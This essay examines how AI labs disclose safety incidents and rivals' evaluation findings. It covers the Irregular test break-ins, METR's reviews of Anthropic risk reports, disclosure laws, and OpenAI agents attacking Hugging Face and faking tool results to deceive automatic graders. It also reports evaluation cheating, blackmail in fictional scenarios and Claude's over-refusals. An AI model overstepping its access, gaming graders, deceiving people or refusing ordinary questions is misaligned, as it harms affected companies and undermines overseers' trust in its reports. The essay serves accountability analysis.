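Irregular could have given the public a fuller account much sooner. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* reported in August that Irregular's website listed Google as a customer. When reporters asked whether other clients had been affected, Irregular declined to give further details, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

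Irregular said it waited to publish its findings until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly, out of respect for their own processes. When The Record covered Irregular's post, it could list only three affected labs, and it noted that Irregular hadn't given the total number of incidents. Irregular's customers pay it and supply the models it tests, so it had good reason not to expose one of them. A lab testing a rival would have less reason to protect that rival, but readers could wait just as long if the lab let the rival decide when to publish.

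### What the timing can and can't show

All four companies used the same vendor, had a similar fault and knew about it by the end of July, so the gap between six days and seven weeks is hard to explain by the time needed to investigate. Google said it had decided that the incidents didn't warrant disclosure, which explains most of the gap. Its threshold for telling the public was higher than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, at least in this case.

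The incidents differed in severity. One of Anthropic's models took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data, while Google said its model had stopped and caused no harm. But Google's model had used other companies' credentials to enter their systems, and customers and other labs could have learned from that in August.

The later disclosures weren't independent of the first. Anthropic named Irregular on 30 July, so OpenAI and Meta could expect questions about their own tests. Nobody knows whether either would have published within days if Anthropic had kept quiet. Meta may also have moved quickly largely because The Information was already reporting the story.

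One set of incidents also can't show how a company usually behaves. OpenAI published within six days of hearing from Irregular, but in September, outside researchers revealed that in May OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Willison described that attack as previously undisclosed. OpenAI would look quick or slow depending on which case a reader chose. xAI doesn't appear in the Irregular case, which could mean that it had no such incident, used other testers or hasn't disclosed one.

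Speed is a poor measure of candour. Meta's statement came only a day after OpenAI's post but contained far less information. Anthropic published the most detail, including the findings that made its models look worse.

Even so, Anthropic's description of the cause changed over the following weeks. In July, it emphasised the operational failure. By the end of August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it didn't believe the incidents were "operational issues alone". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, who says Anthropic also wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, and later walked that back. A rival reviewing the first account might have questioned its emphasis earlier.

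Disclosure also brings scrutiny. Within days of Meta's statement, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned the company's safeguards, monitoring and rules for testing models with reduced protections. Google avoided those questions because it had disclosed nothing. If companies keep seeing that silence spares them scrutiny, they will disclose less unless they expect someone else to reveal the incident.

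### Risk reports with the reviewer's disagreement attached

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it makes its case for how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe, and METR publishes reviews of them. This reverses the roles in a cross-lab evaluation, since the company writes the report and the outsider comments on it. Because both are published, readers can see where Anthropic and METR disagree without guessing how a draft was changed.

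The series began on 28 October 2025 with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and it gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts. When METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it also used its own measurements of the model, so it didn't have to rely entirely on evidence Anthropic had chosen.

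The clearest disagreement came in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's reviewers wrote in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that they didn't think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

Anthropic was expected to revise its report, which could have made METR's criticism look out of date, so METR published two reviews side by side. One covered the report as METR first received it, and the other accounted for the expected changes. An appendix listed the differences between the reviews, and METR recommended that readers use the original. Two rival labs could copy this format with little extra work by publishing the final version alongside the summary they saved before the exchange.

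Anthropic published its next risk report, which was 186 pages long, in August 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that a gap in one of its safety classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi pointed out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the authority to request an outside review but hadn't used it. METR nevertheless reviewed two sections of the report.

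The first of these reviews came out on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. After Anthropic commented, METR made minor changes to wording and clarity and improved part of its methodology, but kept all its conclusions. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access close to an employee's. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms for future work.

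The latest example is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic had said in the August report that it didn't believe its models had reached the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one.

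METR published this while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* noted. A company has a strong reason to delay bad news before a share sale, so the publication date is a good sign.

The evidence behind the disagreement is much harder to inspect. METR published a longer report the same day, based on about 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than it would like.

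Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, acknowledging that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too. The second reason is plausible, but any company could give the first to justify any redaction.

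METR's Ajeya Cotra was blunter than the official review. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she read her colleagues' longer report and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". She was speaking for herself, and her comment doesn't show that Anthropic had the review toned down. Publishing a review next to the company's report lets readers see a disagreement about the conclusion, but they can't judge who is right if the company has removed the evidence.

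### What the law requires

Most of these disclosures were voluntary when the companies began making them. The rules that now matter most are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The account below relies on their texts because no known court decision has interpreted them on these points.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. These larger developers risk a fine of up to $1 million if they release a frontier model without a report. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets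 or public safety, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. They write the framework themselves, so they have a lot of control over what they promise. Calvin criticized Anthropic for writing a separate compliance framework that he considered weaker than its main safety policy, with no binding provisions on models used internally. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it doesn't require them to publish the summaries.

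A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. The definition is narrow. It covers, for example, a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-ins during Irregular's tests probably didn't qualify, since nobody was hurt and the models mostly believed they were following instructions. Even if they had, the reports would have gone to officials and been exempt from public records requests, so Google could have complied fully without telling the public before September.

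**New York's RAISE Act** applies from 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a safety incident.

**The EU code of practice** is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though it still has to comply with the Act. Signatories with the most capable models send the EU's AI Office a detailed report before releasing a model in Europe. They have to publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

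The code's deadlines for a first report on a serious incident range from 2 to 15 days, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It is unclear whether the break-ins were serious enough to count. These reports also go to regulators, so readers in Europe wouldn't necessarily have learned about the Gemini incidents earlier than readers in California.

None of the three requires a lab to publish or report what it finds in a competitor's model. SB 53's duty to report incidents and its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk both cover a developer's own frontier models. But California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so a testing lab could report one if a rival ignored its warning.

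## Checking a published report for softened findings

Few readers of a safety report will see the drafts or comment logs that would show how it changed, but they can check the published text for six possible signs of softening: a summary that doesn't match the body, caveats that protect only one company, adjectives in place of unfavorable numbers, distracting mentions of newer models, undisclosed review rights, and disagreement with independent tests.

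The two reports that Anthropic and OpenAI published in August 2025 are a good place to try these checks, because the labs exchanged results before publishing. All the evidence in this section is published wording, mostly from these two labs and the rest from a company and outside evaluators who described the same incident.

### Does the summary match the body?

The summary is the part most people read, and authors can soften it without changing any data. A reader should check each claim in the summary against the reported results.

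In their summary, Bowman and colleagues judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be "aligned as well or better than our own models overall". The body of the report supports this for o3 but much less clearly for o4-mini, which the authors contrasted with o3 and grouped with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as "worse on many axes". They also found o4-mini better at hidden sabotage than its general ability would predict.

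The claim is too generous, and naming only o3 would have been more accurate. OpenAI could have asked for a kinder summary, or Anthropic could have offered one in the hope of similar treatment, but there are also innocent explanations. "Overall" covers several sets of tests, and o4-mini did well in some of them. Claude Opus 4 had plenty of faults too, so o4-mini could be worse on many measures and still about as good on balance. Eight people wrote the report, and they may not have checked each sentence against the rest.

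OpenAI's own report had a similar mismatch. It called the strength of reasoning models one of the "consistent themes" of the exercise. Yet its scheming tests showed no consistent pattern of reasoning models being more or less aligned, and GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, did best on the questions about real people. The overstatement helped OpenAI's newly launched GPT-5, which it promoted as bringing the benefits of reasoning to all users, so Anthropic is unlikely to have asked for it.

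OpenAI's summary was also kind about the Claude models' habit of refusing to answer factual questions. It wrote that the high refusal rate "shows these models are aware of their uncertainty". OpenAI's own figures for questions about music and entertainment don't fit this well. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 81% of them and answered only a quarter of the rest correctly. Out of 100 questions, that means:

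- 81 refusals
- 19 × 0.25 ≈ 5 correct answers
- 19 × 0.75 ≈ 14 wrong answers

A model with a good sense of its own uncertainty would have refused most of those 14 as well. Some refusals had nothing to do with uncertainty. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 declined on privacy grounds to name the building where a well-known YouTuber got married, while Claude Opus 4 named it.

OpenAI may have chosen the flattering explanation as a courtesy to a rival that was about to publish a report on OpenAI's models. It may also have had an innocent reason to give the Claude models some credit, since it graded a refusal as better than a wrong answer. It then criticised the models for being less useful and often wrong when they did answer. A lab trying to protect its rival would probably have left the 70% refusal rate out of the summary.

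### Do the caveats protect both companies?

A reader can quickly test a caveat by swapping the company names. If the caveat applies equally to both companies' models but appears beside only one, the authors may be protecting that company.

OpenAI's summary fails this test in one place. OpenAI wrote that o3 and o4-mini had hallucinated more "in a challenging setting that restricts tool use such as browsing". The Claude models worked under the same restriction, but OpenAI left that out when it criticised their refusals. The caveat makes OpenAI's models look better, and pressure from Anthropic would probably have had the opposite effect.

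OpenAI's allowance for grading errors helped Claude. OpenAI blamed its automatic grader for "the majority" of the Claude models' shortfall on one jailbreaking test, and its summary put them "on par" with o3 after accounting for those errors. But the errors left part of the gap unexplained, and OpenAI still found o3 more resistant to the common trick of rephrasing a harmful request as a question about the past.

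At least some of the grading errors were real, but Anthropic might have pointed them out and persuaded OpenAI to concede too much. In one test, a landlord who disliked disabled people and families with babies asked what to tell prospective tenants instead of saying so. Claude Opus 4 replied with lawful criteria for choosing tenants, and the grader marked the answer as a failure. OpenAI printed the exchange but didn't publish corrected scores, so readers can judge the mistake but not its overall effect.

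Anthropic's caveats helped both sides too. When it criticized GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for cooperating with misuse, it noted that safeguards outside the models might block much of that misuse in practice. The same was true of Claude, but readers needed to know it about the products being criticized. Anthropic's caveat about its own software on the sabotage test protected Claude and was also correct.

Both labs also declined to make exact comparisons. Bowman and colleagues wrote that they were "not prioritizing precise quantitative comparisons", while OpenAI was "not aiming for exact, apples-to-apples comparisons". They gave almost the same reason, that each lab had better access to its own models and knew them better. The reason was a good one, though two competitors could also have agreed to avoid exact comparisons so that neither would come out as the loser. Each lab still named the models that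 had done better or worse on particular tests.

The reports' wording matches more closely where the labs describe relaxing their safety filters. Both contain the words "that would otherwise interfere with the completion of the", followed by "evaluations" in one and "tests" in the other. Nine identical words are unlikely to be a coincidence. One lab may have seen the other's text, or both may have copied from a shared document, such as the plan for the exercise. This is the best published sign that the labs shared some wording as well as results. But the shared words describe the method, so they don't show whether either lab changed a finding.

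### Do adjectives replace unfavourable numbers?

Authors can leave a bad number in a chart or deep in the text and describe it with a milder word where more people will read it. To check for this, a reader has to find the number that each adjective describes.

Bowman and colleagues wrote that o3 showed "somewhat increased refusals". They gave the figures later, about 4% for o3 and less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. "Somewhat" is reasonable for a difference of a few percentage points but too weak for a rate more than four times as high. But they used equally mild wording for their own model, writing that Claude Opus 4 reported wrongdoing to outsiders more often than the other models, "but only by a modest margin".

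Uneven treatment of the two companies is more suspicious than a single mild word. In its discussion of short factual questions, OpenAI gave the Claude models' refusal rates by subject to two decimal places, but said only that its own models made "significantly more" errors. This may have been innocent, since the main scores were in the charts and the refusals were the more surprising result. Still, someone who read only the text would see precise figures for Claude's weakness and none for OpenAI's.

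### Do newer models blunt the result?

OpenAI mentioned GPT-5 seven times in its 2025 report but never mentioned Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's newer model. It praised GPT-5's improvements in the opening paragraph, before presenting any results. A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had already fixed its problems and Anthropic hadn't.

But OpenAI also had a good reason to mention GPT-5. Many readers would have been using it and needed to know that the results didn't cover it. A reader can separate useful context from promotion by looking for the new model's score on the same test. In discussing its maths tutor test, OpenAI wrote that it had seen "additional progress" on such tasks with GPT-5. It gave no score, although it could have run the test on GPT-5 and published the result.

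Anthropic was no more precise about Claude Opus 4.1. Its summary mentioned GPT-5 only to explain that the model hadn't been available during testing, which is a fair note whether or not OpenAI asked for it. OpenAI could also reduce the effect of Anthropic's criticism by answering it in its own report, without any change to Anthropic's.

### Who reviewed the text, and does an independent test agree?

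Neither 2025 report states who could comment on it, what they could remove, or whether they removed anything important. Anthropic cut details from the conversations it printed, including drug names and the steps for making a biological weapon. Safety is the obvious reason for those cuts, but without a redaction statement, readers can't tell whether OpenAI asked for other cuts.

The strongest check is a test by someone who had no part in the exchange, but no outside group appears to have repeated the two labs' tests on the same models. The labs' own reports do overlap a little. In OpenAI's jailbreaking test, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly easier to jailbreak than the reasoning models, which fits Anthropic's criticism that those two models cooperated too readily with misuse. OpenAI had no reason to exaggerate this weakness, so its result is good evidence that the criticism was fair. But it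 can't show whether Anthropic should have put the criticism more strongly.

The startup Gray Swan has independently tested how often more recent models cheat to get a high score, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch story. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, compared with 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the conclusions, which makes it a useful check on future reports by rival labs. These results can't confirm the 2025 findings, though, because they cover different models and a different behaviour.

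### Anthropic's study of June 2025

In June, two months before the joint reports, Anthropic published its Agentic Misalignment study, which tested its own and its rivals' models in fictional scenarios where they could do harm. The August report describes some of the same results. If no rival had seen the June text in advance, readers could compare the two descriptions almost like a draft and a final version.

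The June text is a doubtful baseline because it is unclear whether Anthropic shared its results with the rivals beforehand. Bowman and colleagues mentioned no early exchange when they recounted the study in August, but that doesn't rule one out. The joint testing also began in June, so Anthropic was already working with OpenAI when the study came out.

The August report kept much of the bad news. It repeated that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had sometimes blackmailed people, leaked confidential documents and taken actions that denied emergency medical care to a dying adversary. GPT-4.1 had misbehaved about as often as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models, and GPT-4o about as often as Claude Haiku 3.5 or slightly less. The authors saw reason for concern about every model they tested from either company.

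They also added in brackets that this had all happened "in unrealistic artificial settings!" The exclamation mark stands out in a technical report, and a nervous rival might well have wanted the reminder. But it was true, and Anthropic had the same interest in including it, since its own models had behaved badly in the same scenarios. The August summary omits the blackmail results, possibly because Anthropic had already published them, but someone who read only that summary would have missed some of the most alarming behaviour in OpenAI's models.

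### Two reports on the Hugging Face incident

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI and a team from METR and Redwood Research published separate reports on the attack by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had reviewed the outside team's drafts, so neither report shows what the team would have written without that review. But comparing the two reports shows what a company chooses to stress when it controls the whole text.

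| Subject | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Mainly 7–13 July | April to July, plus later fixes |
| Agents involved | About 1,200 on the message board, about 700 in the attack | No total |
| Main reason for the attack | To learn how the automatic scorer worked | To find solutions to the tasks |
| Tampering with records | Faked results in about 7% of transcripts | No effect on the logs its graders and monitors see |
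| Agents' own messages | Many quoted | One short message and an invented example |
| Missed warnings | Outside the agreed scope | Several, with dates |

The reports differ most on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents were taking a capture-the-flag hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI wrote that they "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and described the attack as an attempt to find or steal answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already knew how to generate the flags, having worked it out within hours of setting up their message board. But the agents believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. The attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it.

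This difference matters because breaking into another company to help deceive a grader is more worrying than looking up answers, which is a familiar kind of cheating. OpenAI also knew about the other explanation. It had announced in July that the outside assessment would inform its own report (OpenAI, 2026). It may have preferred the more ordinary motive, but its report covered months in which agents often did search for answers, and the agents also downloaded private test files during the attack. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI acknowledged with less emphasis that the models had tried to trick the evaluator.

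The two accounts of tampering are hard to reconcile. According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts with faked tool results. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". OpenAI may have meant that the logs accurately recorded what each agent saw, even when another program had faked it. Neither report makes this clear. According to both, the agents were mainly trying to fool automatic graders rather than people.

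OpenAI called the incident "an outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events, which is harder to accept given its own timeline. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May and gained administrator access to an internal system on 26 June. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to the hacking test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents caused an outage on 4 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) opened with these missed warnings, while OpenAI acknowledged in its introduction only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

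OpenAI itself disclosed the missed warnings and that training had sometimes rewarded its models for cheating. The outside team's terms didn't allow it to cover either subject, so OpenAI's report is harsher on the company's own conduct before the attack. The team's report is harsher on the agents' behaviour during the attack.

OpenAI wrote at length about safeguards in its commercial products that the agents in the test didn't have. It said the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. Several pages later, it attributed what seems to be the same result to its coding product, Codex, and called the experiments preliminary. Wijk and colleagues didn't assess these safeguards, although they thought OpenAI's cybersecurity filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

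Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues didn't print them in full either, but they explained that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one intended method of attack. This makes it harder to see the agents' behaviour as a misunderstanding.

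A short summary can be blunter than the full report. In the introduction to its full report, OpenAI called the agents' actions "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's brief public summary, described them as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

A testing lab can expect a rival's comments on its findings to show similar preferences. The rival will probably favour the more ordinary motive, stress how unusual the circumstances were and point out, perhaps rightly, that its commercial product is better protected.

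### Why the published text can't prove softening

Anthropic's sentence about o3 and o4-mini could have reached its final form in at least three ways, and readers can't tell which from the sentence alone. The authors might have written it that way from the start. They might have first called o4-mini less safe than Claude, then corrected the claim after OpenAI showed that a broken tool had lowered o4-mini's scores. Or OpenAI might have complained without offering any evidence, and Anthropic might have given in.

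Some invented numbers show how little a suspicious phrase adds. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival's comments softened a summary. The reader then finds a generous phrase of a kind that appears in 60% of softened summaries and 40% of honest ones. The chance of softening becomes:

(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 27%

Now suppose the reader also gets the earlier draft and sees that the phrase replaced a harsher one, with no new evidence to justify the change. If that happens in 60% of softened summaries but only 3% of honest ones, the chance becomes:

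(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.03) ≈ 83%

Several generous phrases are weaker evidence of softening than they might seem, because one polite author could have written them all. A reader who looks for softening will find what looks like it in almost any careful report, since caveats and mild adjectives are normal in honest research. It helps to look just as hard for passages that seem too harsh on the rival.

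The checks also can't detect a finding that the authors removed completely. If Anthropic or OpenAI had dropped an entire test from its report at the other's request, the summary and body would still match, the caveats could still be fair, and readers would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.
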